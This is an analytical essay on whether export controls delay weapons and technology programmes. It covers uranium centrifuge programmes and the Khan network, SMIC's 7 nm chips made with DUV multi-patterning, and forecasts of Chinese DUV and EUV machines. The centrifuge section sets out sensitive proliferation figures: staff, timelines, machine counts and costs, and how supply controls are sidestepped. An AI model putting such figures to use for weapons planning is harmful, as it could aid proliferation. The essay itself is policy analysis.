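The centrifuge design came from the Soviet Union, where captured German and Austrian scientists had helped develop a short, simple machine. One of them, Gernot Zippe, went home in 1956. Two years later the US Atomic Energy Commission hired him to rebuild the machine at the University of Virginia, and the US government published his reports. It then persuaded its allies to keep further work secret, but the reports were already in libraries around the world. Within a decade nine countries had working centrifuge programmes.

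In a chapter of *Moving Beyond Pretense* (ed. Sokolski, 2014), Kemp counts 20 countries that acquired centrifuges. Of these, 17 began with small, simple machines, and 14 developed them without foreign help well enough to make weapons. Where he knows the dates, they took 25 months on average, give or take 11, to get a basic centrifuge ready for mass production. The American and British programmes of 1960 each had at most 15 technical staff, ordinary metalworking tools and no relevant experience, and needed about 15 months. Australia's was the slowest independent programme, at almost six years, but it started with three people and never had more than six.

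Kemp also estimates that a weapons plant would need about 5,000 of these machines to produce 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, roughly enough for one implosion bomb, and that a workshop of 15 to 30 people making 20 machines a day could build them in a year. The British programme used unskilled workers, including milkmen, on its assembly line. In 1959 a German firm offered a similar centrifuge for $235, about $1,800 in 2012 money. At that price, 5,000 would have cost about $9 million, not counting the building, pipes and control systems.

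Supplier governments can do little to stop a centrifuge plant that needs few special parts. They control finished rotor tubes, but not the unshaped metal a workshop can make them from. They also control frequency converters designed for centrifuges, but the British powered their first machines with hi-fi amplifiers. They can block ordinary goods too if they know the buyer is making a bomb, but they often don't know. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States learned of it only after the Soviet collapse, 34 years later.

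On this account, the Khan network helped its customers little. Khan brought Pakistan an advanced Dutch centrifuge design that was very hard to make, along with incomplete instructions, and Kemp thinks Pakistan would probably have been quicker working alone on a simple one. The Dutch machine had a long rotor in several sections, so Pakistan needed bellows, which France blocked in 1979. The short Soviet type has no bellows. If Kemp is right, Pakistan could have avoided part of Williamson's two-year delay by choosing a different machine.

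Albright and Hinderstein, by contrast, thought Pakistan could not have developed centrifuges without extensive foreign help. Neither side can prove its case, because Pakistan never tried to base its bomb programme on the simple centrifuge.

Kemp's figures also have limits. The 25 months end when a centrifuge is ready for production. A state must then build thousands more, connect them in cascades, supply them with uranium gas and make the bomb. The average can include only programmes that reached a working design, and most of those were in industrial countries such as Britain, Sweden and Japan. No country is known to have made its first bomb with simple centrifuges it developed alone. Pakistan used the stolen design, and South Africa enriched its uranium by another method.

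Kemp accepts some of this. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that a state must still know how to run a research programme, that Libya and possibly Iraq did not, and that controls can make such weaknesses worse. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* notes that he would keep the controls, since they force states to spend time solving problems they could otherwise avoid. In the chapter he says that curbing purchases delayed Pakistan and Iran, and that a voluntary ban on reprocessing in the 1970s halted several plants. His case against controls is therefore mainly about centrifuges. A state that wants plutonium still needs a reactor, which is hard to hide.

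### What American engineers expected in the 1960s

Kemp supports his argument with secret government studies from the 1960s. The National Security Archive (2012) published several of the American studies with a commentary. In 1960 Union Carbide, an Atomic Energy Commission contractor, estimated how long three types of country would need to produce highly enriched uranium in a small, secret centrifuge plant. It revised the estimates in 1964.

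| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, without knowledge of American work | 1964 estimate, with that knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as West Germany | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Some industry, such as Brazil | 6.5 years | About 9 years, with some imported equipment | About 7 years, with some imported equipment |
| Little industry, such as Egypt | 8 years, with help from an industrial country | Could not do it | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

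Like Kemp, Union Carbide's engineers thought a small plant was feasible for industrial countries and easy to conceal, but they did not think the least industrial countries could build one alone. Experience also made them more cautious. In 1960 they knew of nobody who had run even two centrifuges connected together. By 1964 Union Carbide had built a working cascade and raised its time estimates by as much as three years. Kemp can answer that tools, computers and published research have improved greatly since then.

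These are rare estimates of how much delay secrecy alone might cause. Knowledge of American work would save a highly industrial country about three years and a country with some industry about two, so keeping it secret would have delayed them by about that long if Zippe's reports had not already been public.

In 1964 Union Carbide classed Pakistan among the countries with little industry, which it estimated would need about nine years even with advisers, American knowledge and imported equipment. Pakistan took seven to eleven years, using stolen designs and foreign parts. This is consistent with a delay of two years but not ten. The comparison is rough, because Union Carbide's engineers were considering a different machine and didn't foresee an international campaign against Pakistani purchases.

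### When foreign help helps

If refusing help delays a programme, giving help should speed it up. Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) compiles the cases in which states gave others "sensitive" nuclear assistance, which includes help with building a bomb, transfers of bomb-grade material, and the supply of enrichment or reprocessing plants that could make such material. States that received this help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than states that did not. Kroenig did not measure how many years the help saved, so his result supports the idea behind supply controls but does not show how long they delay a programme. Selection bias may also inflate the result, because states that face a dangerous enemy may both attract more help and want the bomb more.

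Alexander Montgomery found in *Stop Helping Me* (2013) that foreign help can slow a nuclear project down. He used statistical tests across many countries, with a measure of neopatrimonial rule built from a standard database of political regimes. Hymans, replying to his reviewers in McAllister and colleagues, welcomed the result as support for his view that well-run projects gain much from foreign help, while badly run ones gain little and may suffer. Hymans's main example is Yugoslavia, whose young scientists trained in Western laboratories from the early 1950s. Thousands of scientists and engineers then left for good, and when President Tito ordered a bomb in 1974, too few of the people needed to build it remained.

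Fuhrmann doubted that Yugoslavia was typical. He thought Iraq, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Syria would all have had a better chance of success with more trained people. He also had his own theory to defend, having argued in a 2012 book that even peaceful nuclear assistance encourages the spread of weapons. The disagreement is hard to settle with statistics because only ten of the states that pursued a bomb had neopatrimonial tendencies by Hymans's index, and recoding two or three could change the result.

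Kroenig and Montgomery can both be right, because foreign help may raise the chance of success on average while slowing the worst-run projects. If so, refusing help would delay competent states the most. It would have little effect on incompetent ones, and might even save them from wasting years on equipment they could not use.

In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), Eliza Gheorghe looked to the suppliers to explain why only nine states have nuclear weapons when analysts had once expected 25 or more. When many suppliers compete for sales, buyers can play them off against one another and technology spreads. Great powers can prevent this if they agree to limit transfers. The NSG, for example, was possible because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted it. Gheorghe argues that great powers limit transfers best when one power dominates the world and worst when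 several compete, and that intense rivalry among them weakens their efforts further. She compared how far nuclear technology spread in different periods, so her work doesn't give a delay in years either, but it does suggest that the same control list can work well in one decade and badly in another.

### How to tell the causes apart

The best evidence would be a comparison of a programme's purchase records with its engineers' logs. If supply controls caused the delay, work on a machine should stop when a part fails to arrive and resume once the part comes or someone makes a substitute. Work that stays slow even when the engineers have every part would suggest bad management instead. Libya's programme shows signs of both, since it left much of its equipment in crates but also lacked the rotors to finish its machines.

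Export refusals can't directly explain why Iraq's electromagnetic separators never produced highly enriched uranium, since the main parts were not on the nuclear control lists. It is harder to say whether Saddam's interference or Iraq's weak industry was to blame. Comparing the nuclear programme with Iraq's missile and chemical weapons programmes could help, because all three were under Saddam and drew on the same industry.

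Evidence of how a well-run project performs under strict controls would also help. South Africa is the nearest case, and by Hymans's count it took only five years. But he counts from the 1974 decision, and South Africa had announced its own enrichment process in 1970, so his figure leaves out years of the hardest work. A developing country that made bomb-grade uranium with simple centrifuges and no outside help would be the decisive case for Kemp's argument. Such a programme might well have stayed secret, so the lack of a known example is only weak evidence against him.

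## How China makes 7-nanometer chips with older lithography tools

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it makes its 7 nm chips on the older immersion DUV machines that ASML could still sell it. It uses multi-patterning, which takes more steps than EUV and spoils more chips. The technique works well enough that the EUV ban probably did little to delay China's first 7 nm chip, but the ban has done more to hold back the denser generations that should have followed.

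### What one exposure can print

Immersion DUV machines already have the highest numerical aperture in the industry, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i*, and factories need some margin above the physical minimum for k. With a k of 0.28, the half-pitch formula (k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture) gives:

immersion DUV: 0.28 × 193 nm ÷ 1.35 = 40 nm

EUV: 0.28 × 13.5 nm ÷ 0.33 = 11.5 nm

Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives a slightly coarser resolution of 13 nm for a standard EUV machine, which corresponds to a k of about 0.32. No Chinese factory is known to have one. Reports in June 2026 said the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, feared one had reached China, but ASML categorically denied it (Liu, 2026, *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*).

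One DUV exposure can print lines with a half-pitch as small as 40 nm, which is a full pitch of 80 nm. Engineers usually quote the full pitch. The tightest wires in SMIC's newest process have a full pitch of 32.5 nm, which a single EUV exposure could in principle print.

### Double and quadruple patterning

In the simplest kind of double patterning, the factory prints and etches every second line, then coats the wafer again and prints the remaining lines in between. The second set of lines has to land exactly halfway between the first. If the gaps should all be 20 nm and the second set lands 1.6 nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 18.4 and 21.6 nm. The NXT:1800Di, a machine ASML is still allowed to sell to China, has an alignment accuracy of 1.6 nm, according to Heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. ASML's newest DUV machine, which it is not allowed to sell there,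 is accurate to less than 1 nm.

For its tightest layers SMIC seems to use self-aligned quadruple patterning, in which the thickness of a film sets the spacing. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart a chip made with N+3, SMIC's third-generation 7 nm process, for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They worked out how SMIC probably makes the fins, the thin upright ridges of silicon that carry current through the transistors:

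1. A lithography machine prints temporary lines at a pitch of 128 nm, well within its range.
2. A deposition tool covers them with an even film.
3. An etching tool strips the film from the flat surfaces, leaving it only on the two sides of each line.
4. Another etch removes the temporary lines. Two thin walls remain for each one, at a pitch of 64 nm.
5. The factory transfers this pattern to the layer below and repeats steps 2 to 4, which leaves walls at a pitch of 32 nm.

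Stopping after step 4 gives self-aligned double patterning.

The walls run in unbroken parallel lines, so the factory needs more exposures to cut them wherever the circuit requires a gap. These exposures do have to line up with the existing pattern. In *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, the newsletter writer chentfred analyzes a patent application that SMIC filed in October 2024 for lines at a pitch of 24 nm. A single layer would need up to five masks, one for the temporary lines and four for cutting and blocking. Chentfred estimates that quadruple patterning on an immersion machine could reach a pitch of about 19 nm.

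SMIC uses the expensive methods only where it has to. The table compares some of Ahmad and Wagner's measurements of N+3 with those for N6, an improved 7 nm process from TSMC. Several layers of N6 use EUV, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*.

| Layer | Pitch in SMIC's N+3 | Likely method at SMIC | Pitch in TSMC's N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
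| Transistor fins | About 32 nm | Quadruple patterning | 34 nm |
| Lowest wires | 32.5 nm | Quadruple patterning | About 40 nm |
| Second layer of wires | 38 nm | Double patterning | 57 nm |
| Third layer of wires | 40 nm | Double patterning | About 40 nm |
| Fifth to seventh layers of wires | 80–82 nm | Single exposure | – |

Each added step can spoil some of the chips, and these losses compound. If each of thirty extra steps leaves 99 per cent of the chips intact, 74 per cent survive all thirty (0.99^30). At 98 per cent a step, only 55 per cent survive.

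Larger chips have lower yields because each one is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, a process in which 74 per cent of phone processors work will produce only about 22 per cent working chips at five times the size. AI accelerators can be that large, so SMIC's yield on them may be far lower than on phone chips.

### From a bitcoin miner to the Kirin 9030

SMIC's first known 7 nm chip was a bitcoin-mining processor sold under the name MinerVa. TechInsights, a firm that examines chips under electron microscopes, identified it in 2022. In *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, written for the firm, Abt called the chip a big jump from 14 nm, the last SMIC process the firm had seen. He noted that a teardown cannot show which machines made a chip, and he expected SMIC's capacity to be very limited.

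In 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose Kirin 9000S processor was made with N+2, SMIC's second-generation 7 nm process. TSMC and Intel had both made 7 nm products without EUV lithography, as Dick James pointed out in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* after many commentators assumed that 7 nm required it. He thought that SMIC's production was slower and its yields probably lower. Huawei used N+2 again for its next two phone processors and, according to Design & Reuse's *Chinese SMIC Achieves 5 nm Production on N+3 Node Without EUV Tools* (2025), for its Ascend AI accelerators.

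N+3 appeared late in 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the processor in the Mate 80 Pro Max. The process fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, about 5 per cent more than N6. Ahmad and Wagner attribute this density to quadruple patterning and to space-saving layout tricks, such as placing a transistor's electrical contact directly above its active part.

The chip's performance is less impressive. The faster version, the Kirin 9030 Pro, is about as fast as the chips in the best Android phones of three years earlier. Apple's low-power core is 20 per cent faster than Huawei's fastest core at whole-number calculations and draws 1 watt rather than 4.5, so it does more than five times as much work per unit of energy. But Apple uses a newer TSMC process and a better core design, so lithography accounts for only part of the gap.

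A second Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong, is now following SMIC into 7 nm production. *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (Dawn, March 2026), a Reuters report, described a 7 nm line at a Shanghai plant of Hua Hong, the country's second-largest chipmaker. Four unnamed people told Reuters about the line, and three of them said Huawei was helping. One said that Biren, a Chinese chip designer that had lost access to TSMC, was using the line to make prototypes.

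Reuters couldn't establish how Hua Hong had progressed so far. Ahmad and Wagner say SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong on government orders. If so, controls aimed at particular companies will become less effective as the know-how spreads to others.

### Late 7 nm or early 5 nm?

Design & Reuse calls SMIC's N+3 a 5 nm-class process, one generation ahead of N+2. SMIC doesn't use nanometer labels for processes more advanced than 14 nm. SMIC co-founder Xie Zhifeng says that Chinese processors now perform at 7 nm and 5 nm levels and that performance matters more than the label (ChinaTechNews, *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance as Chinese Tech Sector Adapts*, 2026).

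TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) instead classes N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology, significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. According to Wccftech's *Huawei's Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*, TechInsights found little improvement in the transistor layers. Ahmad and Wagner, however, measured transistor gates 9.5 per cent closer together than in N+2, and found that the rows of transistors had shrunk by about as much.

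Transistor density is the fairest way to classify a process, because the nanometre label originally stood for it. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a further SMIC process, which they call N+4, could reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's first 5 nm process. SMIC's N+3 is 18 per cent less dense than N+4 would be and only 5 per cent denser than TSMC's N6, so "late 7 nm" is the better description of N+3.

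### What the gap with TSMC shows about delay

TSMC was making 7 nm chips without EUV in 2018, and SMIC's 7 nm bitcoin chip was identified in 2022. SMIC was also four years behind before the controls. TSMC began producing 16 nm chips in volume in 2015, and SMIC began making chips on its comparable 14 nm process in 2019. If the lag stayed at four years, the controls delayed SMIC's first 7 nm chip by little or nothing.

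That fits how the controls worked at the time. A factory doesn't need EUV to make a 7 nm chip, and SMIC had been working on one for years. The United States did not restrict exports to SMIC until December 2020, and the restrictions were rather loose. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP on toolmakers' sales to China, found that one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. Officials approved 110 and denied 22, though the approvals were very likely for less advanced equipment.

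Controls can delay a chipmaker even if its lag stays the same. Heise reports that SMIC's N+2 process is said to be a close copy of TSMC's first 7 nm process. Copying should have let SMIC catch up faster than it had at 14 nm, so without controls the gap might have shrunk to three years, or even two.

The controls appear to have delayed SMIC more at 5 nm. TSMC reached that generation in 2020. If SMIC had stayed four years behind, it would have matched TSMC's 5 nm process in 2024, but at the end of 2026 its best known process is still less dense. By that reasoning, the delay is at least two years and growing. SMIC might have slowed down anyway, since each generation is harder than the last. GlobalFoundries, a US-based chipmaker that could buy any machine, gave up on 7 nm in 2018 because of the cost.

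Huawei's likely progress without the controls is easier to judge, because it was already one of TSMC's largest customers. In 2020, Huawei and Apple were among the first to put TSMC's 5 nm chips in phones. Apple moved to TSMC's 3 nm process in 2023, and Huawei would very likely have followed within a year. Three years after Apple's move, Huawei has no comparable chip. Its phone processors are therefore at least two to three years late, mostly because the United States cut it off from TSMC rather than because SMIC lacks EUV machines.

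Multi-patterning can still be taken further. Ahmad and Wagner think N+4 is feasible but would take longer than N+3 did and cost more, because more layers would need quadruple patterning. Beyond that, SMIC could move the power wiring to the back of the chip and reach 163.6 million transistors per square millimetre, a density similar to that of the high-performance version of Intel's newest process. Huawei also plans to stack layers of transistors, and it forecasts 295 million per square millimetre by 2031. That figure includes the transistors in every layer above each square millimetre of chip. The same method gives 460 million for an AMD accelerator due in 2026.

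### Yield, cost and capacity

Nobody outside SMIC seems to know its 7 nm yield, and a teardown can't reveal it, because only working chips go on sale. The House committee thought SMIC was making 7 nm chips at significantly reduced yield. In December 2025, Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights expected N+3 to face "significant yield challenges", according to 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*. He based this on how tightly SMIC had packed the wires. Three months later, Reuters cited analysts who said SMIC's 7 nm yields were still weak but gave no percentage.

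According to Heise, N+3 is expensive and probably possible only with subsidies. Yet *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (Luke James, 2026) reports that SMIC had its first $3 billion quarter in 2026, nearly tripled its net profit to $479 million and told customers to expect higher prices. N+3 could still be expensive, because the profit covers the whole company, which also makes older chips, and customers who can't go to TSMC will pay more. The state may also be willing to bear losses that a private firm would not.

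Estimates of capacity differ partly because some are targets. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), which relays a Nikkei report from February, puts China's output of 7nm and 5nm chips at under 20,000 wafers, presumably a month. The target was 100,000 within one or two years, and some of Nikkei's sources mentioned another 500,000 by 2030. Hua Hong would contribute little at first. Reuters' sources expected it to produce a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, which Heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* describes as enough mainly for small production runs.

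Later reports suggest that supply was still tight in the summer. In July, 15 chip designers were competing for SMIC's 7 nm lines, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). SMIC's factories as a whole ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter.

The number of usable chips those wafers produce depends on yield, the share of dies (individual pieces of silicon) that work. Huawei planned for up to 1.6 million dies for its Ascend AI chips in 2026, according to the IEEE ComSoc blog. If a wafer has room for 80 dies, making that many would take 50,000 wafers at a yield of 40 per cent and 100,000 at 20 per cent. The plan included dies Huawei already had in stock, so meeting the target would not prove that SMIC's yield had improved.

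TrendForce relayed a report in December 2025 that multi-patterning, despite its low yield, could narrow China's compute gap with the United States if factories used it on a large enough scale.

### China's stock of imported machines

All of this depends on foreign lithography machines. Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026) estimates that Chinese factories had imported about 343 immersion DUV machines from ASML by early 2026. About 270 were NXT:1980i machines, 28 were newer models and 45 were older. Huxiu cautions that this is a count of imports and that some of the machines may no longer be running. *Lithography War* (2026), by a lithography engineer who writes as @lithos_graphein, puts the number in operation at 350. TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023) gives a much larger figure because it includes measuring equipment and other kinds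 of lithography machine.

Chinese companies bought many of these machines while controls were tightening. The House committee found that China bought 26 per cent of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2022, 45 per cent in 2023 and 70 per cent in 2024. After the Dutch government restricted the newest models in late 2023, Chinese orders for two of them fell to zero and orders for the NXT:1980i, which can also make 7 nm chips, nearly tripled. At the time, the NXT:1980i needed an American licence only if it was going to certain advanced factories, so buyers could order it for factories that officially made older chips. The Netherlands began requiring its own licence for the model in September 2024.

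A rough estimate can be made by assuming that each advanced wafer passes through an immersion machine fifty times, and that each machine handles 3,300 passes a day, half the rated speed of an NXT:1980i. Making 20,000 wafers a month would then occupy about ten machines, and 100,000 would occupy about fifty. The reported 2030 target, a total of 600,000 wafers a month, would need about 300. That is nearly the whole stock, much of which is used to make memory and older chips. On these assumptions, a ban on new sales would hardly limit 7 nm production for the next year or two. By 2030 it could limit output severely, unless China's own immersion machines, which are only now entering production, make up the difference.

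### If ASML stopped servicing them

Ending servicing could have an effect much sooner. Lithography machines require constant maintenance (Fortune, *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines*, 2024). According to Huxiu, a drift of a few nanometers directly affects the yield, and light sources, lenses and wafer stages need new parts on a fixed schedule. Chinese engineers can do routine maintenance but still depend on ASML to repair and calibrate the core modules. The MATCH Act could cut off that help, although negotiators have softened its terms.

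Past predictions of a breakdown have not come true. In 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* suggested that without service and spare parts the machines might stop working by 2025, but SMIC introduced N+3 in 2025. This doesn't show that SMIC can maintain the machines without ASML, because ASML never fully withdrew. The House committee found that ASML was still selling maintenance in China, where it has a repair centre in Beijing, and Huxiu notes that Dutch rules do not ban all servicing.

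ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says that if the company's engineers left, others would soon take over the repairs and China would permanently be able to do without them. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, says the MATCH Act would speed up the development of Chinese rivals (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has a lot of money at stake, since a full ban on immersion sales and servicing would cut its revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, according to a Bank of America estimate cited by Huxiu. Still, Chinese factories have already spent two years upgrading their machines through unofficial channels (Tom's Hardware, *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines*).

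@lithos_graphein opposes a servicing ban for a different reason. ASML's service contracts keep China from getting its parts and the data its machines generate. If ASML stopped servicing the machines, a Chinese toolmaker could take them apart and use the data to learn how ASML improves them. The engineer thinks China is otherwise far from building a competitive machine, so time favours Washington, and it should not give up that advantage.

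A servicing ban would probably reduce yields first, as machines drifted out of alignment, and then output, as spare parts ran out. N+3 would suffer before older processes because its quadruple patterning leaves the least room for error. None of these sources estimates how many months these declines would take, or how soon Chinese technicians could restore the lost output. If they restored it within a year or two, the ban would cause a short delay now and might shorten the longer delay that depends on China's lack of domestically made machines.

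## When China could build its own DUV and EUV machines

Controls on lithography machines work only while China has to import the machines. Forecasts of when Chinese immersion DUV machines could replace those from ASML range from about 2028 to 2038, and forecasts for EUV machines range from around 2030 into the 2040s. Forecasters disagree about the engineering, but they also define success differently. Some mean a working laboratory machine, and others mean a fleet that makes chips for sale.

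### Counting forward from ASML's history

The most detailed public forecast is the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, which Low, Turner and Dean published in June 2026. They start from a base rate, assuming that a task will take about as long as it did before. Nearly all their durations come from ASML's history, because ASML has no competitor in EUV and had 98.7 per cent of the market for immersion machines in 2024.

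The forecasts are for when Chinese factories will use domestic immersion DUV machines to make 7 nm chips on a large commercial scale, and when they will use domestic EUV machines to make chips of 5 nm and below on that scale. A few working chips from a laboratory would not count.

One of their methods compares the timelines of whole industries. Early DUV machines used krypton fluoride (KrF) lasers, whose 248-nanometer light prints coarser patterns than the 193-nanometer light of immersion machines. Nikon delivered the first KrF machine for research in 1988, ASML shipped its first in 1991, and TSMC began making 7 nm chips with immersion machines in 2018. For China, the comparison uses Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), a state-backed firm founded in 2002 that sold its first KrF machine in 2011. For EUV, the timeline abroad runs from 1997, when the research consortium EUV LLC was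 formed, to 2020, when TSMC used EUV for 5 nm chips. China's effort began either in 2015, with the industrial plan Made in China 2025, or in 2021, when Huawei took a central role.

The other method compares Chinese prototypes with ASML's earlier machines. Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai firm linked to Huawei, had an immersion DUV prototype in 2025 that the forecasters judged similar to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML shipped the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips, in 2015. The forecasters matched China's EUV prototype with the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008.

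| Machine and method | Earliest date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, industry history | 2002 + (2018 − 1988) = 2032 | 2011 + (2018 − 1991) = 2038 |
| Immersion DUV, matched machines | 2025 + (2015 − 2007) = 2033 | 2025 + (2018 − 2007) = 2036 |
| EUV, industry history | 2015 + (2020 − 1997) = 2038 | 2021 + (2020 − 1997) = 2044 |
| EUV, matched machines | 2025 + (2020 − 2008) = 2037 | 2025 + (2020 − 2006) = 2039 |

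Low, Turner and Dean conclude that a forecast should start from the mid-2030s for immersion machines and the late 2030s for EUV, then move earlier or later based on other evidence. They think anyone who expects either before 2030 needs strong reasons.

### How much depends on the dates chosen

The two methods give similar answers, but their agreement is weak confirmation because both compare China with much the same history and mostly use the same events as endpoints.

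The starting dates are debatable too. The 2032 estimate matches Nikon's delivery of a machine with the founding of a Chinese company that had no machine. Counting from the first KrF machine each side sold gives 2038. Adding the same thirty years to 2008, when Beijing renewed its lithography programme after SMEE had fallen short, also gives 2038. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004, fourteen years before TSMC's 7 nm chips. If China's equivalent is its first deliveries of immersion machines in 2026, the estimate becomes 2040.

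Matching Chinese machines to ASML's also takes judgement. The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's prototype with ASML's NXT:1950i, which the forecasters date to 2009. That match would give a range of 2031 to 2034 for immersion machines. UBS places China's overall lithography technology at ASML's 2004 level. Applying that estimate to EUV would move the date to 2041.

The range for matched EUV machines is only two years wide because it covers only uncertainty about which ASML machine is the right match. It leaves out uncertainty about how long the remaining work will take, and one company's history isn't enough to estimate how much that time varies. The range is also based on a company that succeeded, whereas Canon and Nikon tried to commercialise EUV and failed. One reader who replied to the AI Futures Project objected that the latest date should be "never".

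Other features of ASML's history make the base rate too slow. ASML improved its DUV machines as its customers moved from node to node, and nobody wanted a machine for 7 nm chips in 1995, so the thirty years to 2018 partly reflect the pace of the whole chip industry. SMIC already has a 7 nm process and could use a good enough domestic machine as soon as it arrived. This argument is weaker for EUV, because chipmakers wanted those machines years before ASML could deliver them.

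ASML also lost time on ideas that failed. It tried liquid xenon as the fuel for its EUV light source before settling on tin droplets, and Chinese engineers can skip that step. If failed ideas took a quarter of ASML's 12 to 14 years, avoiding them would bring the matched EUV forecast forward to about 2034 or 2035. The quarter is illustrative, as nobody seems to have measured the real share.

### Rival forecasts and their milestones

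UBS's September 2026 forecast looks far more optimistic about immersion machines. Its analysts studied Chinese patents, especially for light sources and lasers, and expected immersion machines to reach high-volume production within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). They thought China was unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade. The same month, the head of the semiconductor business at Zeiss, which makes ASML's optics, called 15 years a reasonable assumption for a Chinese EUV machine, according to 凤凰网's *对华禁售EUV光刻机 美欧成最大输家* (2026). The executive admitted that outsiders can hardly tell how far Chinese teams have got.

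Low, Turner and Dean list several other forecasts, including one by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis and others from the RAND Forecasting Initiative and Metaculus. They also describe a proposal by prominent Chinese academics and executives for a trial 7 nm line that uses only domestic equipment. The proposal seems to be meant for the five-year plan that ends in 2030.

| Forecast or target | Milestone | Date |
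|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Domestic immersion machines making 7 nm chips on a large commercial scale | 2032–2038 |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Domestic EUV machines making chips of 5 nm and below on a large commercial scale | 2037–2044 |
| UBS, September 2026 | High-volume production of immersion machines | 2028–2031 |
| UBS, September 2026 | EUV machines | Unlikely before 2036 |
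| Zeiss executive, September 2026 | A Chinese-developed EUV machine | About 2041 |
| ASML's chief executive, 2024 | None: put China 10 to 15 years behind | – |
| Dylan Patel, March 2026 | Fully domestic DUV machines, and EUV machines at a pre-commercial stage | By 2030 |
| RAND and Metaculus | Differs from question to question | – |
| Chinese academics and executives, 2026 | Trial operation of a fully domestic 7 nm line | About 2030 |
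| Chinese government's EUV project | Working chips from the prototype | 2028, or more realistically 2030 |

UBS and the AI Futures Project could both be right about immersion machines, because a company can build dozens of machines that print the features of a 28 nm chip years before any factory uses them to make 7 nm chips in quantity.

Patel's forecast for EUV is easier to fulfil than it sounds. ASML's EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial from 2006 until 2019, so a machine at that stage could still be thirteen years from commercial use. A single prototype might be enough to settle Metaculus's question about a "fully functional EUV lithography machine". The statement by ASML's chief executive describes a lag and gives no date.

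These forecasts are not fully independent. UBS based its 15-year forecast on how long ASML took to get from its position in 2004 to its first mass production with EUV. Low, Turner and Dean use much of the same history. Zeiss and ASML know the machines best, but they also have an incentive to reassure investors.

### SMEE's long wait and Aishengna's first machines

SMEE's record is a good reason for caution about Chinese announcements. In 2002 the government assigned it to build a machine that used 193-nanometer light without immersion. In 2011 it had a prototype that could make 90 nm chips. Low, Turner and Dean say the machine never sold commercially, though Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* describes it as in mass production by May 2025. SMEE's first KrF machine brought in about $50 million before the company dropped it for lack of interest. SMEE's machines have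 sold mainly for packaging, which means enclosing and connecting finished chips and needs much less precision.

In December 2023 an SMEE shareholder announced a machine for 28 nm chips and soon deleted the post. Two years later SMEE won a government contract worth about $16 million for a KrF machine with a resolution of 110 nm and an alignment accuracy of 15 nm. The immersion machine that ASML can still sell to China aligns layers about nine times as accurately.

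Yuliangsheng, founded in 2022, moved faster, and by September 2025 SMIC was testing an immersion machine it had built. On 27 July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing immersion machines. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Aishengna was founded in August 2023, has registered capital of seven billion yuan (about $1 billion) and has taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT.

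Only one unnamed source identified the company, and that source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Reuters expected deliveries later in 2026, but DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered the first five machines.

Five machines are about 4 per cent of the roughly 130 immersion machines that ASML supplies in a year. Tom's Hardware says that many critical components still come from Japan and that late deliveries limited output in 2026. Japan could therefore delay the 2027 target with its own export ban.

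Twenty-five machines could still handle about 50,000 advanced wafers a month if they worked well and matched the pace assumed earlier for ASML's machines. But Aishengna has published no figures for speed or alignment, and poor alignment would spoil multi-patterned chips however many machines it built. If it made 20 a year until 2030, it would have delivered about 85, well short of the roughly 300 that China's reported 2030 target would require.

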